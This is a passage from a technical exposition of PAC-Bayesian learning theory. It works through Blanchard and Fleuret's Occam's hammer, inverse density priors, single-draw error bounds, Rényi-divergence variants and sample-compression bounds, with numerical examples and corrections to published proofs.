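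**Exponential.** For multiple tests, Blanchard and Roquain favour exponential distributions, which commit less firmly to a guess than a point mass does. With mean m,

β(x) = m · ( 1 − e^(−x/m) (1 + x/m) ).

The table gives the extra penalty for each at four densities. The last row is for a mixture of power laws, which the next subsection explains.

| Inverse density prior Γ | θ = 10 | θ = 1000 | θ = 100,000 | θ = 10⁹ |
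|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass at 0.001 | 4.6 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Exponential, mean 0.001 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 14.5 |
| Uniform (k = 1) | 3.0 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Power law, k = 8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Power law, k = 999 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Log-uniform, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | no guarantee |
| Average of power laws, 1/k uniform | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

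In the running example (1000 examples, 5% training error, δ = 0.05, density 1000), the bound on the drawn classifier is 8.7% without any extra penalty. It rises to 9.2% with the log-uniform prior, 9.3% with k = 8 and 10.1% with the uniform prior. Reasonable choices of Γ give similar bounds. A poorly chosen Π can loosen the bound far more, because ln θ has no upper limit when the posterior falls in a region where the prior has almost no mass.

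### The best k, and why the data may not choose it

The power law has a convenient property: for θ ≥ 1 its extra cost is linear in ln θ. The average extra cost then depends only on the average of ln θ, which is the KL divergence if the density is at least 1 wherever the posterior has weight. Call the value that the learner expects L. Setting the derivative of ln(k + 1) + L/k to zero gives k² = L(k + 1), hence

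k = ( L + √(L² + 4L) ) / 2,

which is close to L + 1 for large L. The extra cost at the best k is close to 1 + ln(1 + L). For L = ln(1000) ≈ 6.9 the formula gives k = 7.8, hence the k = 8 in the table. The guess can be rough: any k between 5 and 13 costs only about 0.1 more than the best one.

In the first version of their paper, from 2006, Blanchard and Fleuret fixed k = n − 1, which adds about ln n at practically any density. They chose this value to make the result look as much as possible like a PAC-Bayesian bound in Langford's tutorial. It is hard to defend as a way to get tight bounds, since it is optimal only if L is about n − 2. At that density the bound is worthless, because a limit of 1 on the kl divergence allows a true error of 63% even with no training mistakes. The published version leaves k open.

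Choosing k after seeing the density of the drawn classifier amounts to using the largest β over all k, and that function breaks the area rule. If the learner may use any positive k and densities never exceed 1000, the area is 1.88 instead of 1, so the failure probability can reach 9.4% instead of 5%. (The circle construction below attains this figure if Γ is the distribution that corresponds to the oversized β.) With no limit on the density the area is infinite, because the extra term in the bound, minimised over k, grows only like ln ln θ.

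Averaging over k is valid, however. Because β is linear in Γ, any average of weighting functions with weights fixed in advance is also a weighting function. In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2020) study the same problem for calibrators, which are decreasing functions that turn any p-value into an e-value. They show that a decreasing nonnegative function on [0, 1] is a calibrator exactly when its integral is at most 1. Their standard family is κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, which is the power-law density with κ = 1/k. They warn that taking the maximum over κ after seeing p does not produce an e-value, but integrating over κ does. Near zero, the integrated function behaves like 1/(p ln²p), which is smaller than the unattainable 1/p by only a factor of ln²p.

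The same mixture, used as an inverse density prior, gives the last row of the table. At θ = 1000 its penalty is 4.1, about one unit more than for the best k, but the learner does not have to guess L. Its extra penalty grows like 2 ln ln θ.

A learner could also set k using part of the sample and compute the bound on the rest. This isn't worthwhile for k alone, because the bound would lose examples to reduce the penalty by perhaps one unit. It makes more sense if the same examples also help to choose Π. Blanchard and Fleuret hoped that priors depending on unknown quantities, which the data can approximate, would sharpen the method. Blanchard and Roquain listed adapting both priors to the data as future work.

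### Letting Γ depend on the classifier

So far all classifiers have shared one Γ. The appendix of *Occam's hammer* removes this restriction by using the general level function min(δG(h, t), 1), and the area rule then applies to all classifiers h and inverse densities t jointly.

To see what this allows, fix h and let w(h) be the integral of G(h, t)/t² over t, which is the part of the total that h receives. G(h, t)/w(h) then satisfies both rules for a weighting function, so it comes from some prior Γ(·|h) on inverse densities:

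G(h, t) = w(h) · ∫₀ᵗ u dΓ(u|h).

A general level function is thus equivalent to a joint prior over pairs of a classifier and an inverse density. The product π(h)β(t) in the main theorem is the case where the two are independent. The paper's formula for the joint prior omits the factor w(h), and this omission is correct if Λ is also the prior over classifiers. Blanchard and Fleuret used the product for simplicity and left the general form for later applications.

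Letting the second prior depend on the classifier helps when the class is mixed. Suppose half of the first prior's mass lies on 500 simple rules with mass 0.001 each, and the other half is spread smoothly over linear classifiers. The posterior gives a rule at most weight 1, so the density at a rule never exceeds 1000. The second prior for the rules can therefore safely be a point mass at 0.001, which gives each rule a total penalty of 6.9, as in the union bound. The density at linear classifiers has no such limit, so the learner can use the power law with k = 8 for them, with a total penalty of 10.0 when the density is 1000.

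With k = 8 for the whole class, a learner that settles on a single rule would also have a penalty of 10.0. The point mass has a drawback too, because spreading the posterior over many rules does not reduce the penalty. If the learner seems likely to spread its posterior, the power law may be the better choice for the rules as well.

### When the guarantee is exact

The union bound with a prior is a special case of the hammer, so the hammer inherits the tightness that Langford showed for the union bound. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes it as an open question whether PAC-Bayesian bounds can be as tight as the union bound. Blanchard and Fleuret find the inherited tightness unsatisfying because it only concerns learners that return one classifier. Their circle example covers learners that return sets, for almost any distribution Γ on volumes between 0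 and 1. In this example, the learner returns an arc whose length V follows Γ, and a share δ of the arc fails on every sample.

Each classifier h has a statistic X_h, and its level-α bound fails when X_h is at least t(α), the value that X_h reaches with probability α. The short arc is the first δV of the returned arc. On each sample, X_h equals g(V) for every classifier on the short arc, where g is a decreasing function. All other classifiers share a lower value Y, drawn independently of V and of the arc's starting point U.

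X_h reaches g(v) only if h lies on the short arc and V is at most v, an event with probability δβ(v). So g(v) is the threshold t(δβ(v)), and the classifiers on the short arc exactly reach the threshold for the theorem's level δβ(V).

Suppose Γ is uniform, δ = 5% and every X_h has a standard normal distribution. If V = 0.4, the level is 0.4%, the short arc has length 0.02, and every classifier on it has the value 2.65. If V = 0.1, the level is 0.025%, the arc has length 0.005, and the value is 3.48. In both cases, all classifiers off the arc have values below 1.96. A learner can therefore recover U and V by finding the arc of classifiers with values above 1.96 and dividing its length by δ.

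This last point answers an objection that Blanchard and Fleuret themselves raised in 2006, when they called the choice of the returned set "somewhat artificial" because it did not seem to depend on the data alone. The published proof still contains two slips. The theorem counts failures with X_h > t, but the values on the short arc equal the threshold, so the condition has to be X_h ≥ t. The proof also separates the two groups of values at the upper δ-quantile, whereas a given classifier lies on the short arc with probability δ times the mean of V, which is 2.5% here.

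The example works because the inequalities in the theorem's proof hold with equality. No classifier outside the returned set fails at any level the theorem can prescribe, and no classifier inside it fails at a level below the prescribed one. Each bad event also occurs with the maximum probability allowed.

Blanchard and Fleuret read the example as support for calling Γ a prior, since the bound is exact when the volume of the returned set follows Γ. But the bound can also be nearly exact when the volume has another distribution, if the share of failures varies with the volume. For example, suppose Γ is still uniform but the volume V has density 2v, which favours large sets, and the short arc's length is the smaller of δ/2 and V. Every classifier's bound is still valid, and the mean share of failures is 4.9%.

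Lehmann and Romano's construction, which violates the bound at the linear level, also attains equality at the hammer's own levels. With probability δ it draws a set size i from Γ and then picks i tests at random, all of which fail at the level for that size. With probability 1 − δ nothing fails. Blanchard and Roquain checked that, when the procedure returns a set, its size follows Γ. The whole set fails on 5% of samples here, whereas on the circle 5% of the set fails on every sample. The mean share of failures is 5% in both cases, so a bound on that mean does not distinguish them.

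### The Gaussian question

Blanchard and Fleuret acknowledge one defect they could not remove. Each X_h can have a normal distribution, but the family is not a Gaussian process, which would require any collection of the X_h to be jointly Gaussian. Two classifiers on the circle have the same value on some samples and different values on others, where only one of them lies on the short arc. If these values were jointly Gaussian, their difference would also be Gaussian, and so would be zero with probability 0 or 1.

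Statistics such as the training error are averages over n data points, while the circle describes a single observation of the whole family. The average of independent copies of a Gaussian process is the same process scaled down, so a Gaussian example would also be an example with a real sample. They suggested looking for a stationary process on the circle.

When Γ is a point mass, equality is easy to attain with Gaussian statistics. If two classifiers have statistics X and −X, where X is standard normal, and each bound is used at level δ/2, the two bounds cannot fail together. The probability that one of them fails is therefore exactly δ, and a learner that returns the failing classifier attains the union bound. Equality is harder to attain when Γ spreads over many volumes.

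For a finite list with Γ(i) proportional to 1/i, Wei's bound for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suggests that Gaussian data are far from attaining equality. According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), the distributions that attain the worst case under arbitrary dependence are "far from Gaussian". Wei also proves that, for two-sided Gaussian tests, the probability of finding any set whose members all fail at the linear level is at most e ≈ 2.718 times the nominal level.

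With 1000 tests and δ = 5%, this Γ turns the hammer's level into the linear level at 0.67%. A learner that searches for sets consisting only of failures, as in Lehmann and Romano's construction, therefore succeeds on at most 1.8% of samples, compared with 5% in the worst case. For one-sided tests driven by a few common Gaussian factors, Wei also gives a formula for the largest mean share of mistaken rejections at small nominal levels, which is roughly 0.8% here. Neither result covers every way of choosing the set or every Γ, so the original question remains open in general.

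## An error bound for one classifier drawn from the posterior

Occam's hammer needs a family of bad events and two priors before it gives a bound on an error rate. Blanchard and Fleuret take the bad events from Chernoff's bound and use the power law, one of the inverse density priors compared above. The result is Proposition 3.1 of their paper. A learner looks at the sample S, settles on a posterior, draws one classifier h from it and keeps h. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together,

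n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ln((k + 1)/δ) + (1 + 1/k) · ln₊ θ(h).

As before, the divergence counts as zero if the training error exceeds the true error. Here ln₊ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero, and k is a positive number the learner fixes in advance.

This guarantee suits anyone who receives one classifier and keeps using it. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs a single, reproducible answer and a system that draws a new classifier for every prediction might give the same patient different answers.

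### The derivation

1. For a fixed classifier h, let B(h, α) be the set of samples with n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) > ln(1/α). By Chernoff's bound, a sample falls in this set with probability at most α. A higher α lowers the threshold, so the set grows with α. At α = 0 the threshold is infinite and the set is empty. The family therefore meets all three conditions of the theorem.
2. Let the reference measure Λ and the complexity prior Π both be the prior. Then π(h) = 1 for every h, and θ(h) is the density ratio between posterior and prior.
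3. Let Γ be the power law with density (1/k) · u^(1/k − 1) on the interval from 0 to 1. Its weighting function is β(x) = min(x^(1 + 1/k), 1)/(k + 1).
4. The hammer reads the bound of the drawn classifier at level δβ(1/θ(h)). If θ(h) is at least 1, this is δ · θ(h)^(−(1 + 1/k))/(k + 1). If θ(h) is below 1, it is δ/(k + 1).
5. In both cases, the logarithm of one over the level is exactly ln((k + 1)/δ) + (1 + 1/k) · ln₊ θ(h).
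6. By the theorem, S lies in B(h, α) at this level with probability at most δ. Otherwise n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) is at most the expression in step 5, which is the proposition.

Blanchard and Fleuret print the inequality in step 1 in the wrong direction in both the 2006 and 2007 versions, but the rest of their proof uses the correct event and the proposition holds.

The positive part ln₊ keeps the bound from getting tighter when the posterior gives a classifier less weight than the prior does. With plain ln θ(h), the guarantee can fail. For example, take k = 1, δ = 5% and a learner that ignores the data, with a posterior whose density is 1/4 on one half of the prior's mass and 7/4 on the other half. Without the positive part, the bounds on the two halves would have levels of 40% and 0.8%. The learner draws from the first half with probability 1/8, so if each bound fails as often as its level allows,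 the total failure probability is 5.7%, which exceeds δ.

The area rule for weighting functions shows that if the density never falls below 1/T, leaving out the positive part raises the failure probability by at most a factor of T^(1/k). That factor is 1.33 when k = 8 and T = 10, and practically 1 when k is near n.

### The running example

With 1000 examples, 5% training error, δ = 0.05 and a density of 1000, the learner's two terms at k = 8 are ln(180) ≈ 5.2 and 1.125 · ln(1000) ≈ 7.8. Dividing their sum by n bounds the divergence by 0.0130, and inverting kl gives a true error of at most 9.3%. The Seeger–Maurer bound gave 9.5% for the mean error of the same posterior. The single-draw bound is slightly lower because it replaces the term ln(2√n) ≈ 4.1 with the power law's ln(9) + ln(1000)/8 ≈ 3.1.

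In this example every classifier that the learner can draw has the same density, since the posterior is the prior restricted to a region. For most posteriors, the bound depends on which classifier comes out. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* counts this as the main disadvantage of single-draw bounds, because it makes them harder to optimise. Gaussians show how large the variation can be. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at v and the posterior a Gaussian centred at m, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. The learner draws the parameters m + ε, where ε is the random displacement from the centre. Then

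ln θ(h) = ‖m − v‖²/(2σ²) + ε · (m − v)/σ².

The first term is the KL divergence D, and the second varies from draw to draw with mean zero and standard deviation √(2D). If D is ln(1000) ≈ 6.9, the standard deviation is 3.7. With 5% training error, a draw one standard deviation below the mean gets a bound of 8.4%, and a draw one standard deviation above it gets 10.1%. About 3% of draws have a density below 1. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, write Blanchard and Fleuret's bound for this Gaussian case with k = n and without the positive part, whose omission does almost no harm when k is this large.

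### Replacing Chernoff's bound by the exact binomial

Since the hammer accepts any suitable family of bad events, a learner can replace Chernoff's bound with Langford's binomial tail inversion at the same level. In the running example, the level is e^(−12.96), or about 2.3 in a million. The largest true error at which 50 or fewer mistakes have at least this probability is 8.9%, compared with 9.3% from Chernoff's bound. The gain is larger on small samples. With 100 examples, 5 mistakes and the same density, the bound drops from 23.6% to 22.1%. With no training mistakes, the two bounds are equal because both solve (1 − p)^n = level.

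Blanchard and Fleuret expected such an improvement for finite samples and planned an extensive comparison using simulations. They used Chernoff's bound in the paper only to make it easier to compare their result with earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds.

### What the 95% refers to

Because δ covers the sample and the draw together, it does not directly bound the share of the posterior that fails on a given sample. When δ = 0.05, the posterior weight on classifiers that violate their bounds averages at most 0.05 over samples. By Markov's inequality, this weight is at most √0.05 ≈ 0.22 on at least a fraction 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78 of samples. This guarantee is much weaker than the 95% might suggest, and a stronger one requires a smaller δ. Setting δ = γη is enough to ensure that at least a fraction 1 − γ of the posterior satisfies its bounds on at least a fraction 1 − η of samples.

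| Guarantee (k = 8, density 1000) | δ | Chernoff's bound | Binomial tail inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawn classifier, with joint probability 95% | 0.05 | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| 95% of the posterior on 95% of samples | 0.0025 | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 99% of the posterior on 99% of samples | 0.0001 | 10.4% | 10.0% |

The second and third guarantees are only slightly looser than the first because the bound depends on δ through its logarithm. The strictest row gives the most protection against an unlucky sample and raises the error bound by about one percentage point.

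### Redrawing

If the learner rejects a classifier because of its training error and redraws until it gets a better one, the guarantee no longer covers the result, as with the best of ten draws discussed earlier.

Redrawing in search of a low training error can make a violation of the bound much more likely. A classifier violates its bound when its training error is too low for its true error, so violators tend to be among the classifiers with the lowest training errors. If 5% of the posterior violates the bound on every sample, and these classifiers have the lowest training errors, a single draw is a violator with probability 5%. The draw with the lowest training error is a violator with probability 40% among ten draws and 99.4% among a hundred.

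A learner that wants several draws can divide δ among them. If it decides on ten draws beforehand and uses δ/10 for each, all ten bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and it may keep whichever classifier it likes. In the running example, this raises the bound from 9.3% to 9.7%. The earlier remedy of multiplying the density by ten gives a slightly looser bound of 9.8%. If the number of draws is not fixed in advance, the learner can use δ/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th draw. These values sum to δ, so it may stop whenever it wants, and stopping at the tenth draw gives a bound of 10.2%.

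### Classifiers that nobody drew

On a continuous class, neither the proposition nor the KL-based bounds give a guarantee for a posterior concentrated on a single classifier, because that posterior has no density with respect to a smooth prior. If the learner instead spreads the posterior over a ball around the classifier, the proposition's level falls to zero and its bound rises to 1 as the ball shrinks.

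On an uncountable class, no method can guarantee a bound for every learner using only the probability that each classifier's bound fails. Let the classifiers be the points of a circle of circumference 1. Each sample determines a uniformly random point U on the circle, and the level-α bound of h fails when h is closer to U than α/2. Every classifier's bound then fails with probability exactly α, as the assumptions allow. But a learner that returns U picks a classifier whose bound fails at every positive level, on every sample. This problem does not arise on a countable class, because the prior can give each classifier positive weight.

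This problem is easy to miss in the Gaussian example. At the centre m of the posterior, ln θ equals D, so the formula gives 9.3% if D = 6.9 and the training error is 5%. That figure is not a valid guarantee for the centre, because a learner that always returns the centre has not drawn it at random from the posterior. Describing the centre afterwards as a draw from a Gaussian around it does not fix this. Anyone who wants to use the centre needs an extra argument that relates its errors to those of nearby classifiers.

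### Back to an averaged bound

Blanchard and Fleuret call the single-draw statement stronger than an averaged one, since an averaged bound follows from it. This is their Corollary 3.2. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample (the paper prints "with probability δ"), the posterior ρ that the algorithm returns satisfies

n · kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (1 + 1/k) · KL(ρ‖π) + ln((k + 1)/δ) + 3.5 + 1/(2k).

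The left side again counts as zero if the mean training error exceeds the mean true error. The proof has to show that on most samples the single-draw bound holds for most of the posterior, and that where it fails, it usually fails by only a small amount.

1. For each whole number i ≥ 1, apply Proposition 3.1 with δ/4^i in place of δ. The failing share of the posterior then has mean at most δ/4^i over samples. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/2^i with probability at most δ/2^i.
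2. These probabilities add up to δ over all i. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the failing share is at most 1/2^i for every i at once. The remaining steps fix such a sample.
3. Let F(h) be the amount by which n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) exceeds the right side of the proposition. Replacing δ by δ/4^i raises that right side by 2i · ln 2. Step 2 therefore limits the share of the posterior on which F(h) is above 2i · ln 2 to 1/2^i.
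4. The mean of F is at most the area under its tail probabilities. Adding up strips of width 2 ln 2 and heights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on gives 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.8, which the paper rounds up to 3.
5. Since kl is convex in its two arguments together, the mean of kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) over the posterior is at least kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)).
6. The mean of ln₊ θ(h) exceeds the KL divergence only through classifiers with density below 1. Under the prior their contribution is the mean of −θ ln θ, which is at most 1/e ≈ 0.37. The paper rounds this up to 1/2. Collecting the terms gives the corollary.

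In the running example, the corollary gives 10.0% for k = 8. With k = n − 1, it looks almost the same as the bound in Langford's tutorial, which has ln((n + 1)/δ) and an unmodified KL divergence. Langford's bound also gives 10.0% here, but the corollary's extra terms, at most 4/n after the division by n, raise its bound to 10.6%. The Seeger–Maurer bound, at 9.5%, remains the best of these for the mean error. Deriving the corollary through the single draw adds about 3.5 to the numerator, mostly because the proof applies Markov's inequality separately to each level and then adds up the failure probabilities.

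### From one algorithm to every posterior

Corollary 3.2 covers only the posterior that one algorithm returns, whereas Langford's bound covers every posterior simultaneously. Viallard and colleagues also require the algorithm that maps samples to posteriors to be chosen beforehand. Choosing it beforehand makes no difference for a statement about the sample alone.

By Maurer's argument about rules, the corollary holds for all posteriors at once. This is because it holds for any algorithm, including a hypothetical one that returns a posterior violating the bound whenever such a posterior exists.

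The only technical condition is that the imagined algorithm is a measurable function of the sample, so that the probabilities exist. The proof of the hammer does not need this condition, because it bounds the failing share by a quantity that depends only on the sample. Applying Markov's inequality to that quantity in step 1 makes steps 2 to 6 hold for every posterior.

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, nevertheless prefer to state results for one fixed rule. They argue that the "for all posteriors" form hides the posterior's dependence on the data, and that a single rule already covers a family of distributions with parameters learned from the sample.

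The imagined algorithm may choose any posterior after seeing the sample, but it must do so before drawing a classifier. Otherwise, it could draw from a concentrated posterior and then claim the prior as its posterior. The density would then be 1, and the bound in the running example would fall from 9.3% to 7.5% without justification.

### Classifiers built from a few training examples

*Risk Bounds for Randomized Sample Compressed Classifiers* (Shah, 2008) applies the hammer to a case where the list of classifiers depends on the data. A sample-compressed classifier is one that a fixed procedure can rebuild from a small subset of the training examples, called the compression set, and a short message with any further information. These classifiers can't be listed before seeing the sample, so the prior cannot be a distribution over classifiers in the usual sense.

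The way out is to put the prior on descriptions. A description consists of the positions of the compression examples in the sample, such as "the 3rd, 17th and 40th", and a message. The learner can list all positions and messages in advance. Shah's prior first chooses the size d of the compression set, with a probability p(d) that should favour small sets, and then gives all sets of that size the same weight. Once the d compression examples are given, the classifier is fixed, and the other n − d examples are independent of it. Chernoff's bound therefore applies to the training error on those n − d examples, and the bad events satisfy the hammer's conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the drawn description,

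(n − d) · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ln((k + 1)/δ) + (1 + 1/k) · ln₊ θ(h),

where R̂(h) now counts mistakes on the n − d examples only, and θ is the density ratio between posterior and prior over descriptions. Shah introduces the bad events with the same reversed inequality as the original paper.

The choice of positions loosens the bound considerably. With n = 1000, a compression set of 20 examples, no message and equal probability for each of the 1001 possible sizes, a single description has ln(1/prior) ≈ 102.5. If the classifier makes 49 mistakes on the other 980 examples, the union bound on its error is 21.4%. Spreading the posterior evenly over a million such descriptions reduces the logarithm of the density to 88.7. With k = 90, the hammer then gives a bound of 20.6% for a drawn classifier with the same number of mistakes. The gain is small because a million sets are still a tiny fraction of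 all the possible sets of 20 examples.

Shah also derives a version with the binomial tail inversion, but drops the positive part of the logarithm. The level in the printed theorem is higher than Occam's Hammer allows whenever the posterior gives a description less weight than the prior does, so the theorem is not valid as stated. Restoring ln₊ makes it valid.

An averaged bound follows as in Corollary 3.2, except that the factor n − d varies between descriptions, so averaging the left side does not directly give a statement about the mean errors. Shah therefore draws from a rescaled posterior that divides each description's weight by its n − d. The factor then cancels, and the bound contains the average of n − d under the rescaled posterior. Setting k = n − 1 almost reproduces an earlier bound by Laviolette and Marchand (2007), but the KL term is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1), and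 the remaining extra terms add at most 4/(n − d), where d is now the average size of the compression set. Shah states the result for all posteriors at once, which the argument about the imagined algorithm justifies.

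## Single-draw bounds from exponential moments, and their link to the hammer

Occam's hammer bounds the error of a single drawn classifier using bad events and two priors. The exponential quantities in the change-of-measure proof give a similar bound with a much shorter proof. Viallard and colleagues credit the first single-draw bounds to Catoni's 2007 monograph and Blanchard and Fleuret's 2007 paper. Catoni's theorem uses one particular function f, and Rivasplata and colleagues proved it for arbitrary f in 2020. They called their result new, though "akin to" Blanchard and Fleuret's bound.

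### Dividing by the density ratio

Take any function f(h, S), and let ξ be the mean of e^f when S comes from the data distribution and h from the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw of h from the posterior,

f(h, S) ≤ ln θ(h) + ln(1/δ) + ln ξ.

1. Let W = e^(f(h, S))/θ(h). Hold S fixed and draw h from the posterior. Dividing by θ undoes the reweighting, as in the Donsker–Varadhan argument, so the mean of W is at most E_π[e^f].
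2. Averaged over samples as well, the mean of W is at most ξ.
3. By Markov's inequality, W reaches ξ/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise e^f is below θ(h)ξ/δ, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

The proof of the averaged theorem applies Markov's inequality to the posterior mean of W and uses Jensen's inequality to show that the posterior mean of ln W is at most the logarithm of the posterior mean of W. The single-draw proof applies Markov's inequality to W itself, so ln θ(h) for the drawn classifier replaces the divergence.

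With f = n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), ξ is at most 2√n, which gives

kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( ln θ(h) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

In the running example (1000 examples, 5% training error, density 1000, δ = 0.05), this bound is 9.5%. This equals the Seeger–Maurer value, but it now applies to the classifier that the learner keeps. Catoni's f has ξ = 1, so his single-draw bound is the 2007 formula with ln θ(h) in place of the KL divergence. It gives 8.7% if the learner happens to fix λ = 590 in advance.

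Unlike the hammer's proposition, this theorem holds without taking the positive part of the logarithm, so a draw with density 1/4 lowers the numerator by ln 4 ≈ 1.4. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, write a positive part into the square-root form of the bound, but they define it in a way that reduces to the plain logarithm, which is valid.

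The prior may even depend on the sample, because steps 1 to 3 do not exchange the averages over samples and classifiers; only the usual calculation of ξ does. Rivasplata and colleagues use this freedom to choose a Gibbs prior, with weights proportional to exp(−γR̂(h)) relative to a fixed base measure. For f = √n(R(h) − R̂(h)), they show that ln ξ is at most 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + ln(1 + √e). If the learner draws from this prior, then θ(h) = 1, and with γ = √n the gap between true and training error is at most 32 percentage points for n = 1000 and 3.2 for n = 100,000.

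Using the single-draw bound requires the value of θ(h), and for a Gibbs posterior the normalising constant makes that hard to compute. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use an identity from statistical physics. Let r(t) be the mean training error of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature t. For a draw at inverse temperature λ,

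ln θ(h) = ∫₀^λ ( r(t) − R̂(h) ) dt.

If h makes no training mistakes, its log density is the area under the curve r(t). Suppose r falls linearly from 50% at t = 0 to zero at t = 40. The area is then 10, and with 1000 examples the kl bound on the true error is 1.7%. (The explicit formula from Maurer and colleagues gives 3.4%.) If r instead falls linearly to zero at t = 4000, as it might with random labels, the area is 1000 and the bound is 63%. The drawn classifier fits the sample perfectly in both cases, so the bounds differ only because of the training errors at higher temperatures.

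### Replacing the density ratio by a divergence

Viallard and colleagues replace ln θ(h) with a quantity that does not depend on the draw. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(ρ‖π) = ln( E_π[θ^α] ) / (α − 1),

which tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1. With s = α/(α − 1), their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over sample and draw,

s · f(h, S) ≤ D_α(ρ‖π) + (s + 1) · ln(2/δ) + ln E_S E_π[e^(sf)].

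1. Hold S fixed and draw h from the posterior. By Markov's inequality, e^f is at most 2/δ times its posterior mean, except with probability δ/2.
2. The posterior mean of e^f is the prior mean of θe^f. By Hölder's inequality it is at most (E_π[θ^α])^(1/α) · (E_π[e^(sf)])^(1/s).
3. The last factor depends only on S. Markov's inequality over samples bounds E_π[e^(sf)] by 2/δ times its mean, except with probability δ/2.
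4. A union bound combines the two, and taking logarithms and multiplying by s gives the theorem.

For α = 2 and f = (n/2) · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), the bound on n · kl is D₂(ρ‖π) + 3 ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n). In the running example, every classifier in the posterior's region has density 1000, so D₂ is ln(1000). The resulting error bound is 10.9%, compared with 9.5% from the theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues.

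For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, D₂ is twice the KL divergence D, which widens the gap. If D = 6.9, the Rényi bound is 12.0%. The other theorem gives 9.5% for a draw with average log density and 10.8% for one whose log density is two standard deviations above average. In general, the Rényi bound is smaller only if ln θ(h) exceeds its mean by more than D + ln(8/δ²). At δ = 0.05, that is at least four standard deviations for every value of D, and fewer than one draw in 30,000 exceeds the mean by that much.

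Viallard and colleagues accept the looser bound because it is easier to minimise by gradient descent. In the Gaussian case, with posterior centre m, prior centre v, standard deviation σ and random displacement ε, the derivative of ln θ(h) with respect to m is (m − v + ε)/σ². In a network with a million weights, ε has length about 1000σ, while a KL divergence of 6.9 corresponds to a distance of only 3.7σ between m and v. Each step therefore follows a complexity term that is almost entirely noise, although the noise averages out over many steps. D₂ = ‖m − v‖²/σ² contains no ε. (What this did for trained networks belongs with the experiments.)

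A learner can train with one bound and certify with another, because the theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues holds for any training rule. It can minimise a bound based on D₂, draw a classifier and then certify it with ln θ(h), provided it commits to that certificate beforehand. In the Gaussian example, a typical draw would then get a certificate of 9.5% instead of 12.0%.

Much of the worse dependence on δ comes from using Markov's inequality twice, although Viallard and colleagues describe it as the trade-off for a general result with a divergence. Let A(S) be the factor (E_π[θ^α])^(1/α) from step 2. For every sample, the posterior mean of e^f/A(S) is at most (E_π[e^(sf)])^(1/s), and by Jensen's inequality the mean of this over samples is at most (E_S E_π[e^(sf)])^(1/s). Applying Markov's inequality once to e^f/A(S) then replaces (s + 1) ln(2/δ) with s · ln(1/δ). For α = 2 and δ = 0.05,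 that lowers the term from 11.1 to 6.0 and the bound in the running example from 10.9% to 10.1%. An information-theoretic theorem in the same paper also has this better dependence on δ, but nobody can compute its bound because the prior and divergence term depend on the unknown data distribution.

### The hammer as Markov's inequality for p-values

Markov's inequality allows a threshold that depends on the data. If E is an e-value, the indicator of the event E ≥ t is at most E/t for every t, including a t chosen after seeing E. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) identifies this inequality as the step that lets a user pick the error level after seeing the data. The same argument for a p-value p would need 1/p to be an e-value, but 1/p has infinite mean when p is uniform between 0 and 1. This is why reading bounds at the linear level can fail. The weighting function β of Occam's hammer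 avoids this problem by turning p-values into e-values. This gives a second proof of the theorem that is not in *Occam's hammer*, whose appendix integrates over level sets of the posterior density.

Let p(h, S) be the smallest level at which S is a bad sample for h. For a fixed h, p(h, S) ≤ α with probability at most α, so p(h, S) is a p-value. For q > 0, let β⁻¹(q) be the smallest x with β(x) ≥ q, and set F(q) = 1/β⁻¹(q), or F(q) = 0 if β never reaches q. Then F(q) ≥ t exactly when q ≤ β(1/t).

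1. The area under F is 1. The values of q with F(q) ≥ t form an interval of length β(1/t), so the area is the integral of β(1/t) over all t > 0. Substituting y = 1/t turns this into the integral of β(y)/y², which is 1 for every inverse density prior Γ.
2. Fix h and abbreviate c = δπ(h). F never increases and p(h, S) is at least as large as a uniform number in distribution. The mean of F(p(h, S)/c) over samples is therefore at most the integral of F(u/c) for u from 0 to 1, which is at most c.
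3. The hammer's bound for the drawn classifier fails only if p(h, S) ≤ δπ(h)β(1/θ(h)), or equivalently if F(p(h, S)/(δπ(h))) ≥ θ(h).
4. By Markov's inequality in its indicator form, the probability of this event is at most the mean of F(p(h, S)/(δπ(h)))/θ(h). The posterior has density θ relative to Λ, so the division by θ(h) cancels the reweighting. What remains is at most the integral over Λ of the mean in step 2, and therefore at most the integral of δπ(h), which is δ.

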